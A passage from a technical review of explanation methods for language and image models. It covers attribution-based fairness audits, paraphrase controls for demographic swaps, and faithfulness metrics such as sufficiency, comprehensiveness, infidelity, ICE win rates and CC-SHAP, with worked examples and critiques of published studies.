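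The classifier's confidence could also explain part of the correlation. Removing or swapping a word doesn't change a predicted probability much when it is close to 0 or 1, but almost any edit can change an intermediate one. Removal scores and swap effects would then rise and fall together even for words unrelated to identity. Repeating the calculation with a random word from each comment would show how much of the correlation comes from confidence.

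The reason may not matter to an auditor who only needs to decide which predictions to check first. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen's predictions into halves by the length of the gradient for the identity word. Swapping the race changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 points in the other half. Asking Qwen whether bias had influenced its predictions was much less useful. It answered yes for 86 of the 4,000, and those were less unfair on average than the rest.

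Attributions that scored well on faithfulness were not reliably better at finding unfair predictions. On BERT, DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness, 16.1 against 4.8 for the length of the gradient, but a lower correlation with unfairness, 0.40 against 0.50. Wang and colleagues point out that the faithfulness test masks words while their fairness measure swaps groups, so a method can predict the effect of masking well and still predict the effect of swapping poorly.

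### Choosing the fairer model

Auditors may also want to know which of several models is fairest. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder, six of them trained with bias-reduction methods, and four ways of prompting each decoder. They ranked the versions by the average size of the identity words' attributions on one set of comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on another set.

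No attribution method was consistently as good as swapping the words in the first set and measuring unfairness directly. For the decoders, the direct measure ranked the versions perfectly, though this is less impressive with only four of them. It also had the advantage of measuring the same quantity in both sets, but an auditor who can swap words has no reason to give that up, especially as a full set of leave-one-out scores took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change the attributions as well as the behaviour, so that scores from different versions are no longer comparable.

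A model can also be fairer by one definition and less fair by another. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped reduced the average effect of a race swap from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the model's miss rate for toxic comments now differed by 18 points between comments about Black people and comments about white people, up from 10. Neither the attributions nor the direct measure predicted such gaps between groups better than chance.

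### Paraphrases as a control

Swapping words avoids having to choose how to represent a missing word, but language models often change their answers after even trivial edits. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that an auditor should compare the effect of a swap with that of a change that should not matter.

A text can convey a patient's gender through pronouns, a name or an entry such as "gender: female". According to an argument from causal inference, "the effect of gender" has no single value if the model responds differently to these versions. Any particular edit changes both the gender and the wording, so either could have caused a change in the output.

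The first experiment used 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for which the patient's gender should make no difference. Yang and colleagues swapped all the gendered words and counted how often the model chose a different answer. As a control, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of each question. They tested two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | *p*-value |
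|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if swaps had no more effect than paraphrases. The smaller model changed its answers to about 137 questions (14.9%) after gender swaps and about 130 (14.1%) after paraphrases. This comparison gives little reason to think that gender matters more than wording, though an auditor who saw only the first figure might report serious gender bias. The larger model changed its answers half as often, but gender swaps changed about 13 more answers than paraphrases did.

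The control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the demographic swap it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues let paraphrases change 60% of a text's tokens instead of 5%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A paraphrase that changes too little would therefore make the model look more biased than it is, and one that changes too much would hide the effect of the swap. Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that each swap changed and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share. In one case the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one.

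They also tested whether the procedure would miss a known effect or report a spurious one. For the positive check, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 87% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 96% of the time, far more often than after paraphrases. For the negative check, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. Only one of the five measures showed an effect in the smaller model, and only barely (*p* = 0.046). The positive check is easy because the edit reverses the correct answer, so it does not show that the procedure would detect a subtle bias.

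### Published audits with the control added

Yang and colleagues then applied the control to data from earlier work on bias.

| Data | Models | Attribute changed | Result compared with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender, writing style | 5 of 120 tests significant, none for gender |
| DiscrimEval | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender, race, age | None of 14 contrasts significant |
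| Q-Pain | GPT-2 Large, Qwen3 8B and 32B | Race | None of 6 tests of direction significant |
| Bias in Bios | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Gender | A consistent shift of about 0.5 in log-odds |

MedPerturb contains descriptions of 100 patients. Its makers had found that changes of gender and style affected language models more than they affected human experts. Yang and colleagues asked two Llama 3.1 models whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. They made four edits to each description: swapping the gender, removing all signs of gender, adding words of uncertainty such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests across the edits, questions and models. Five tests were significant, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model.

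The choice of control affected these verdicts too. When the control was an irrelevant sentence about a family member added to the prompt, uncertain language also had significant effects. But one added sentence changes far fewer tokens than a rewrite in a different style. Colourful language changed the smaller model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the added sentence did, and 17 points more often than the paraphrases did. The 17-point figure may still be a little too high, because GPT-5.2 often could not produce a paraphrase that changed as much of the text as the rewrite did. For the gender edits, the paraphrases closely matched the amount of text changed in 196 of 200 cases.

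MedPerturb can also be used to compare removing gender with swapping it in the same model. In a weaker test without paraphrases, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to every version of every question and checked whether an edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, swapping the gender did so on two of the three questions and removing it did so on none, so an auditor would have reported sensitivity to gender only after swapping it. This contrast may be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues did not test the difference between the two edits directly, and for most patients the model gave the same answer every time. With paraphrases as the control, neither edit had a significant effect.

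The biographies gave a different result. Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3 models the biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked which occupation the person had. For each biography they took the log-odds of "professor" after a gender swap, subtracted the log-odds after a paraphrase, and fitted

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

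where $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger, so turning a man into a woman made "professor" less likely. With 4,472 biographies, chance is not a plausible explanation.

A shift of 0.5 in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but the models were usually so confident that a shift of that size seldom changed the answer. Swaps changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. An auditor who counted changed answers would find almost none of the bias that is clear in the log-odds. That bias could matter if an employer ranked candidates by the model's score instead of using its yes-or-no answer.

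### Why a null result does not show that a model is unbiased

Most of these tests measure how much the answers change but ignore the direction. Suppose that changing a person's race raises the log-odds of approval by 0.5 in every scenario, while paraphrasing raises them by 0.5 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 0.5 in the other half. A test of size would show no difference between the two edits, even though the effect of race always favours the same group and the effects of paraphrasing cancel out.

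DiscrimEval consists of decisions such as whether to approve an application. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. No demographic contrast was significant compared with paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues tested only the size of the changes here, not their direction. They explain that their test of direction fits less well when every profile is compared with a single reference, a white man aged 60. An auditor could still check whether the paraphrases moved the answers in a consistent direction, as the change of race did. Without that check, the null result is weak evidence that the model treats the groups alike. It also does not overturn the original DiscrimEval study's findings of bias in Claude 2.0, because it comes from a different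 model.

In the Q-Pain data, which concern pain treatment, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant for GPT-2 Large, and for 4 of those 5 the matching paraphrase also had a significant effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent racial bias may be general sensitivity to wording. That is possible, but two significant effects can differ in size and direction, so finding both does not show that sensitivity to wording explains the differences between groups. Their separate tests of direction are better evidence because they compare the change of race with the paraphrase directly. Those tests found no significant bias against Black or Asian patients in any of the three models.

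Small samples are another reason for caution. MedPerturb has 100 patients and DiscrimEval 70 scenarios, and the significance threshold was strict because there were many tests. The smallest *p*-value in the DiscrimEval data was 0.007, which would be significant in a single test but was above the corrected threshold of 0.0036.

Paraphrases can change the meaning slightly, especially in medicine, where a different word for a pain can suggest a different illness. The control then includes real differences in content, so a bias has to be larger to be detected. Developers can also build models that look unbiased under such audits.

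Yang and colleagues describe their null results as a failure to distinguish the swap from the control. Even where that conclusion is right, the model may be unfit for use. If 14.9% of its medical answers change with the patient's gender and 14.1% change with the phrasing, gender may not be the main problem, but patients still get unreliable answers.

### A name-swap audit in ten domains

Basu and Chakraborty used a simpler control in a much broader audit, *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026). They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten domains, including hiring, lending, criminal justice and healthcare, and gave samples of them to 11 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each case had two versions. In the demographic cases, the versions differed in a name or another sign of identity, such as "James Smith" in one and "Jamal Washington" in the other. Other cases changed the prestige of a source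 or rephrased the same fact, such as by giving a survival rate instead of a death rate.

As a control, Basu and Chakraborty used 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". About 5% of the decisions changed. Demographic swaps stayed within this noise level, changing 2.2% of decisions on average and at most 4.7% in any domain. Basu and Chakraborty infer that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. Overall, changing the prestige of a source altered 5.8% of decisions and rephrasing altered 5.0%, which is hardly above the noise. In finance, however, prestige altered 22.6% and rephrasing 20.4%. It is debatable whether the prestige effect is a bias, since an investor may have good reason to trust a bank's analyst more than an anonymous blog.

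Changing a name had surprisingly less effect than changing punctuation or a synonym. This may be because some synonym swaps changed the facts of the case. "Significant" and "substantial" can describe the strength of the evidence, which should influence a decision. If so, the control would set the noise level too high.

A single noise level of 5% is also a poor fit for 11 different models. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions across all three kinds of swap, so its noise is probably far below 5%, and a test against that level would miss a real demographic effect of 4%. Each model also had only ten cases for each combination of domain and type of swap. At least three of the ten decisions would have to change to differ significantly from 5% noise, even without a correction for the 330 planned tests. Basu and Chakraborty also describe a control that replaces random words with others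 of the same length, which is closer to Yang and colleagues' matching.

The rate of changed decisions also doesn't show who gained and who lost. If 4% of decisions change and all the changes favour James over Jamal, the model discriminates, but if half favour each name, the changes may be noise. An auditor who has already run both versions of every case can count the changes in each direction without running the model again.

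## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

Auditors seldom have a planted cue to check an attribution against, so they usually test its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model used, by removing the highest-scoring words. The removal method therefore affects both the explanation and its faithfulness score.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. It combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. Such a selection of words is called a rationale. An auditor can also get a rationale from an attribution method by taking the highest-scoring words.

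Let $R$ be the rationale, $x_R$ the text with only those words kept, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the text with those words removed. With $f$ as the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text,

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency, because removing the other words should change the prediction little, and high comprehensiveness, because removing the rationale should change it a lot.

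The two measures can favour different explanations. In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "superb, not bad" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and one explanation picks out "superb" while another picks out "not".

| Rationale | Output with only this word | Output without this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
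| not | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

For the input "superb, not bad", one explanation of a positive prediction might select "superb" and another "not". The first scores better on sufficiency, because "superb" is enough for a positive prediction and "not" means little alone. But removing "superb" leaves "not bad", which still keeps the output fairly high, while removing "not" leaves "superb, bad", so the second explanation scores better on comprehensiveness.

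An auditor also has to decide how many words to keep or remove. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average length of the human rationales or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The film reviews they used average 774 tokens, so at the 1% setting comprehensiveness removes about eight tokens, while sufficiency removes all but about eight. Sufficiency therefore depends much more on how the model handles very incomplete text.

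DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words for comparison. On e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, random rankings had a sufficiency score of 0.487 and rankings by attention weight had 0.583. Lower scores are better, so the words with the most attention preserved less of the prediction than random words did. On film reviews, attention did much better than random, scoring 0.097 against 0.330.

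Attention matched the human rationales for film reviews more closely than LIME did, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness. An explanation can therefore look convincing even when another is more faithful.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues found sufficiency and comprehensiveness better than other measures at picking out faithful rationales. It adds that both produce out-of-distribution texts because they keep or remove each token entirely.

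### How a test can favour one method

The comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale is the model's output for the full text minus its output without that word, which is also the word's leave-one-out score. Therefore, no method can score higher than leave-one-out on the comprehensiveness of one-word rationales if the test and the explanation remove words in the same way. If the explanation deletes words but the test replaces them with a mask token, another method can score higher. Pham and colleagues found a bias of this kind in the deletion metric that had made Input Marginalization look effective.

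The number of words removed together matters as well. Infidelity, another common measure, compares the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that occurs. Let $I$ contain a one for each word removed and a zero for each word kept, so that $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of the removed words' attributions. Then

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x_{\setminus I})]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

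where the average is over the removals in the test and lower is better.

In the earlier example of "not bad", leave-one-out gave the two words 0.60 and 0.30, and the Shapley values were 0.25 and −0.05. If the test removes one word at a time, leave-one-out predicts every change exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.12. If the test removes both words at once, the output falls by 0.20, which the Shapley values predict exactly. Leave-one-out predicts a fall of 0.90 and has an infidelity of 0.49.

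*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the general result that for any fixed distribution of removals, a regression yields the attribution with the lowest infidelity. In the example, a test that removes "not" alone, "bad" alone and both together equally often favours scores of 0.37 and 0.07, which match neither method's scores. The same explanation would be best under every test if each word's effect did not depend on the other words, but in language models it usually does.

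### Random words as a control

A large change in output is weak evidence if removing any words would have caused it. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with random sets of words. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions.
2. Remove the rest, either by deletion or by "retrieval infill", which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. A blacklist excludes tokens that tend to indicate a label.
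3. Measure how much of the prediction remains.
4. Repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
5. Calculate the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

The measure in the third step is normalised score retention:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(R) = \frac{f(x_R^{\,o}) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

Here $x_R^{\,o}$ is the text left after removal method $o$ removes everything outside the rationale, and $\varnothing$ is the prompt with no text. A value of 1 means the rationale retains the whole signal, and 0 means the model does no better than it would without the text.

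Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives this phrase a probability of 0.78 of being positive, compared with 0.50 for the empty prompt. The explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| What the model processes | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
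| Signal retained | 79% | 39% |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |
| Verdict | Faithful | Weakly faithful |

With deletion, the retained signal is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. With infill, it is 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39. The explanation is the same in both columns, so the lower score must come from the removal method.

However, the grade is inconsistent with the framework's own scale. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 60% as faithful, 55–60% as weakly faithful, 50–55% as near-random, and anything lower as "anti-faithful", or worse than random. A win rate of 68% should still count as faithful.

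One text is also too little evidence for a verdict. Beating 46 of 50 random sets gives a *p*-value of (4 + 1) / (50 + 1), or 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five words allow only ten different pairs, so the 50 random sets include many repeats and probably the explanation itself, which cannot beat itself. On very short texts, this pulls the win rate of even a random explanation below 50%. The framework's main results are averages over as many as 500 texts per dataset, so a single text has little effect on them.

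### How often the verdict changed

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, sentence pairs from e-SNLI, and news topics. They took attributions from attention weights and from gradients. For attention, switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence, in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The table lists these five and two others.

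| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill | Crosses 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% | Yes |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% | Yes |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% | Yes, upwards |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% | No |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% | No |

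With Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, an auditor would have judged the attention scores clearly faithful under deletion but worse than random under infill. The auditor would also have preferred attention under deletion and the gradient under infill, because the gradient's win rate was 83.7% under deletion, slightly below attention's, and 83.4% under infill. The gradient's steady win rate makes it unlikely that infill simply stopped the model from doing the task.

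Such large gaps were unusual. Half of the 28 gaps were no larger than about 3 percentage points, and only 4 exceeded 10. The number of changed verdicts also depends on the threshold. It would be 3 at 50% and 6 at 60%. Basu and Chakraborty do not base their 55% threshold on how the explanations would be used, so the 18% share of changed verdicts is only a rough guide to how often the removal method matters.

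On long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to the damage deletion does to long texts, but deletion damages the random sets just as much, so the damage alone would not lower the win rate. It could lower the rate if the model's output on such fragments barely depended on which words remained, because the explanation would then score about the same as the random sets.

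With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these 18 used gradients. The gradient often gave the highest score to a function word near the start of the text. For Llama 3.1, it scored "a" highest in the sentence with "gorgeous", and its win rate there was 0%. But some of the 18 may be no worse than random, because 7 were within four percentage points of 50% and the confidence intervals given for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either side.

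A low win rate does not prove that the chosen words had no influence, either. This test measures whether the words suffice on their own, whereas a gradient measures how the output responds to small changes with all the other words present. In the "superb, not bad" example, "not" would fail a sufficiency test even though removing it halves the output.

### What the control leaves in

Comparison with random sets cancels out damage that affects every set of words equally, but a removal method can also interact with the particular words that an explanation keeps. In a smaller test of GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with the unknown-word token and 13.4% with padding. The random sets received the same tokens, so if the tokens had only turned the output into noise, the win rate would have been near 50%. A rate of 13% means that the model did consistently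 worse with the words that attention picked than with random words. The paper attributes this to "degenerate outputs" and recommends against such tokens for decoders, but does not investigate why the effect is so one-sided.

Infill can produce text that is not ordinary English, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", although Basu and Chakraborty describe it as staying closer to the training distribution. The inserted words come from other texts and can also carry some of the signal that the method is supposed to remove, or add a competing one. The blacklist for news topics blocked no words, and 18 topic words remained available. In a check of 490 texts, 3.7% contained a word that should not have been there. Win rates for those texts differed from the rest by 3 points. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few affected texts to reliably detect a small effect.

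Other choices mattered as much as the removal method. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 the same review task with five prompts, and the win rate for attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. On German texts, it rose from 47.2% to 66.6% when the share of tokens kept increased from 10% to 50%. GPT-2 also classified only 52% of the reviews correctly with the standard prompt, so many of these explanations concern guesses. The results may not carry over to larger models, or to methods such as integrated gradients, which Basu and Chakraborty did not run on the larger decoders because it needed too much memory.

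*ICE* improves on raw scores. In a separate comparison, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the written reasoning of ten frontier models. They counted a raw score above 0.5 as a positive verdict under the older approach, and compared this with a win rate above 55%. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was only 20%, because removing random steps usually did even more damage. Basu and Chakraborty chose the 0.5 cutoff themselves. DeYoung and colleagues had set no pass mark and had already reported scores for random rankings. *ICE* adds a statistical test against random sets and a second removal method.

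### Deletion and insertion tests for images

Researchers who explain image classifiers often use a deletion score. They replace pixels with a baseline, starting with the most important according to the explanation, and add up the model's outputs along the way. A low total is good because it means the output fell quickly. For an insertion score, they start with an image made entirely of the baseline and restore the real pixels in the same order, so a high total is good. For a simple enough model, the baseline's effect on these scores can be calculated with arithmetic.

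The linear model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). A saliency map scores each feature by its gradient, giving 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, giving 3 and 5, so $x_2$ ranks first.

- If removal sets a feature to zero, removing $x_2$ first gives outputs of 3 and 0, a total of 3. Removing $x_1$ first gives 5 and 0, a total of 5. Gradient-times-input wins.
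- If removal subtracts random noise that averages 0.5, removing $x_2$ first gives average outputs of 7.5 and 6, a total of 13.5. Removing $x_1$ first gives 6.5 and 6, a total of 12.5. The saliency map wins.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tries to prove that, for linear models of any size, a zero baseline favours gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and two other methods, while a noise baseline favours saliency maps. The proof for noise mistakenly adds noise between 0 and 1 instead of subtracting it, which raises the output for features with positive weights and makes the saliency order the worst instead of the best. The main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when the baseline is noise, and on the weights multiplied by the feature values when it is zero. The model is fully known and no input is out of distribution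 for it, so training data cannot explain why the two baselines favour different methods.

Picard and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on more than 2,000 photographs with over 15 attribution methods. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed considerably with the baseline. The ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but about 80% of that score came from images that were far out of distribution, judging by how much the network's internal representation of them differed from that of the nearest ordinary image. They infer that insertion gives the highest scores to whichever method makes the image recognisable soonest. If so, the insertion rankings agree because all the tests share this flaw, and their stability does not make insertion the better test.

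Among the baselines compared, those that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the network's logits, also made the images less realistic. Having another model fill the gap does not solve this trade-off. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a realistic replacement for the snow is more snow, so the classifier's output hardly changes. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" in text has the same problem. Retrieval infill avoids it by choosing words without regard to the sentence, so the result reads strangely.

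Picard and colleagues proposed a compromise, an image optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are all zero. It removed information with less loss of realism than the standard baselines. However, each network needs its own image, so an auditor comparing two networks this way has to change the baseline along with the model. Applied to text, the same optimisation would produce embeddings that match no real word.

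### Measurement error or several quantities

When the verdict on an explanation changes with the removal method, there may be one correct answer that some tests get wrong, or "faithful" may cover several properties and the tests measure different ones.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* supports the first view. It defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a set of interventions if the attribution predicts their effects within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. GPT-2's training did not prepare it for texts full of padding, so on this definition the 13% win rate comes from an invalid test and can't be used to judge whether attention is faithful.

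Some tests also look statistically unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They found that measured faithfulness could change substantially with details such as whether pixels were replaced with the average colour or random colours. They also found that different measures did not capture the same underlying property. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of models that read documents, found moderate correlations between some faithfulness measures, but two measures showed no correlation with the others. Those two also failed to distinguish reliably between explanation methods, so noise is a likely cause of the missing correlation.

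Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make the case for the second view. They argue that any such test involves three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results.

Requiring an explanation to accurately reflect the model's behaviour does not settle any of them. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Better measurement would not remove this kind of disagreement. Even if the classifier in the "superb, not bad" example handled every altered text perfectly, each explanation would still score better on one of the two tests.

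The two views are compatible, because an auditor can reject invalid tests and still have several valid ones left. It is harder to tell which kind of disagreement a particular gap represents. If the gap closed once the model had learned to handle altered text, measurement error would be the better explanation. Hase and colleagues found that differences in accuracy between removal methods almost disappeared after such training, but they did not repeat the comparison for verdicts on faithfulness. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor needs to know about the model in use.

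The gap for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs could be of either kind. Deletion tests whether the chosen words are enough on their own, and infill tests whether they are enough when surrounded by unrelated words. An auditor of a spam filter might care more about the second test, since spammers can pad their messages with irrelevant text.

Shanklin and colleagues use the setting to narrow the choice. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant notice of their main reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the form and purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. Sarpong and Commey go further, writing that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". This is too strong if it means that such disagreement contains no information,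 because an explanation that holds up under deletion but not infill shows that the model responds differently to the two kinds of text.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing with at least two removal methods and treating the results as bounds. Reporting both results is sensible, but the right answer may not lie between them, because both methods can err in the same direction. For GPT-2, the unknown-word token and padding gave win rates within a percentage point of each other and more than 45 points below the rate for deletion. Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they distort the text differently.

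## Tests of whether explanations agree with one another

Auditors can also check whether two explanations agree, without first deciding what a faithful explanation looks like. They can compare two attribution methods on the same prediction. They can compare the words that led a model to its answer with the words that led it to its written explanation. Or they can compare the reasons a model states with what happens when the auditors change its input. None of these comparisons proves an explanation right, because two explanations can share an error.

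### Methods that favour certain positions and words

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested six attribution methods on BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT. They trained the models on sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas in random order, with random labels. Neither the tokens nor their positions predicted the label, so each position and each kind of token should have received the highest score about equally often. The table shows how far each method departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three datasets.

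| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

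On ModernBERT with periods and commas, the gradient usually gave the top rank to a token at the very start of the text, while integrated gradients tended to rank periods above commas. An auditor comparing the two would have found a disagreement unrelated to the task.

Baselines cannot fully explain the position preferences, because the gradient needs no baseline and still had the strongest preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Multiplying a gradient by the word's embedding gives a rough estimate of the effect of replacing that embedding with zeros. This multiplication weakened the gradient's position preference in five combinations but strengthened that of integrated gradients in all six, so comparison with zeros had no consistent effect. Kamp and colleagues did not vary the baseline or the replacement token, so it is unclear how much either contributes to the other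 methods' preferences.

Some of the preference for certain token positions may also come from the models. A network trained on random labels can still respond more to its first token than to its tenth. Kamp and colleagues argue that every method would then show the same preference. But a gradient measures the effect of small changes to the input, while LIME measures the effect of removing tokens, so the two could disagree even if both describe the network correctly.

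They also found that the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was always the one furthest from an even spread, and they cautiously suggest that outlying explanations are less reliable. The finding is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to even, the one that differs most from them will usually be the furthest from even. The suggestion would be wrong if most of the methods shared an error, as LIME and SHAP might if they used the same replacement token.

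The preferences were weaker on a real task, detecting statements about cause and effect. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all not, and appeared in all six orders, so the most influential sentence should have come first, second and third equally often. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence. ModernBERT's were spread almost evenly across the three positions for texts without causal statements. Three positions leave less room for a preference than 20, but both models had learned this task nearly perfectly, and the results on random labels may exaggerate the problem for models that have learned their task this well.

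### Comparing an answer with its explanation

A model can write a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of such explanations measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, also measures consistency, but it compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation:

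1. Have the model answer a question, and compute the Shapley value of each input token for the answer.
2. Have the model explain its answer, and compute the Shapley values of the same input tokens for each token of the explanation.
3. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token, so that outputs with large and small values count equally.
4. Average over the output tokens. This gives one vector for the answer and one for the explanation.
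5. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

With $\phi_j^t$ as the Shapley value of input token $j$ for output token $t$, and $T$ output tokens, steps 3 and 4 give

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

and with $c^P$ for the answer (the prediction) and $c^E$ for the explanation,

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^P\, c_j^E}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^P)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^E)^2}}$$

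A score of 1 means the answer and the explanation depend on the input words in the same proportions, and −1 means the proportions are exactly opposite.

Suppose a model reads the email "Verify your account", answers "phishing" and gives the explanation "suspicious request". The numbers in this example are invented, and each output word is one token.

| Output | Shapley values of "verify", "your", "account" | After division |
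|---|---|---|
| "phishing" | 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| "suspicious" | 0.00, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.8 |
| "request" | 0.08, 0.08, 0.24 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

The explanation's vector is the average of the last two rows: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The numerator is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.18. Both vectors have a squared length of 0.54, so CC-SHAP is 0.18 / 0.54 = 0.33. The score is low because the answer depends mainly on "verify" and the explanation mainly on "account".

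Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each. Average scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than their base versions.

### How removal can create agreement

Parcalabescu and Frank say that one advantage of CC-SHAP is that it needs no specially edited inputs. But CC-SHAP computes Shapley values from copies of the input with words missing, so its score still depends on altered text.

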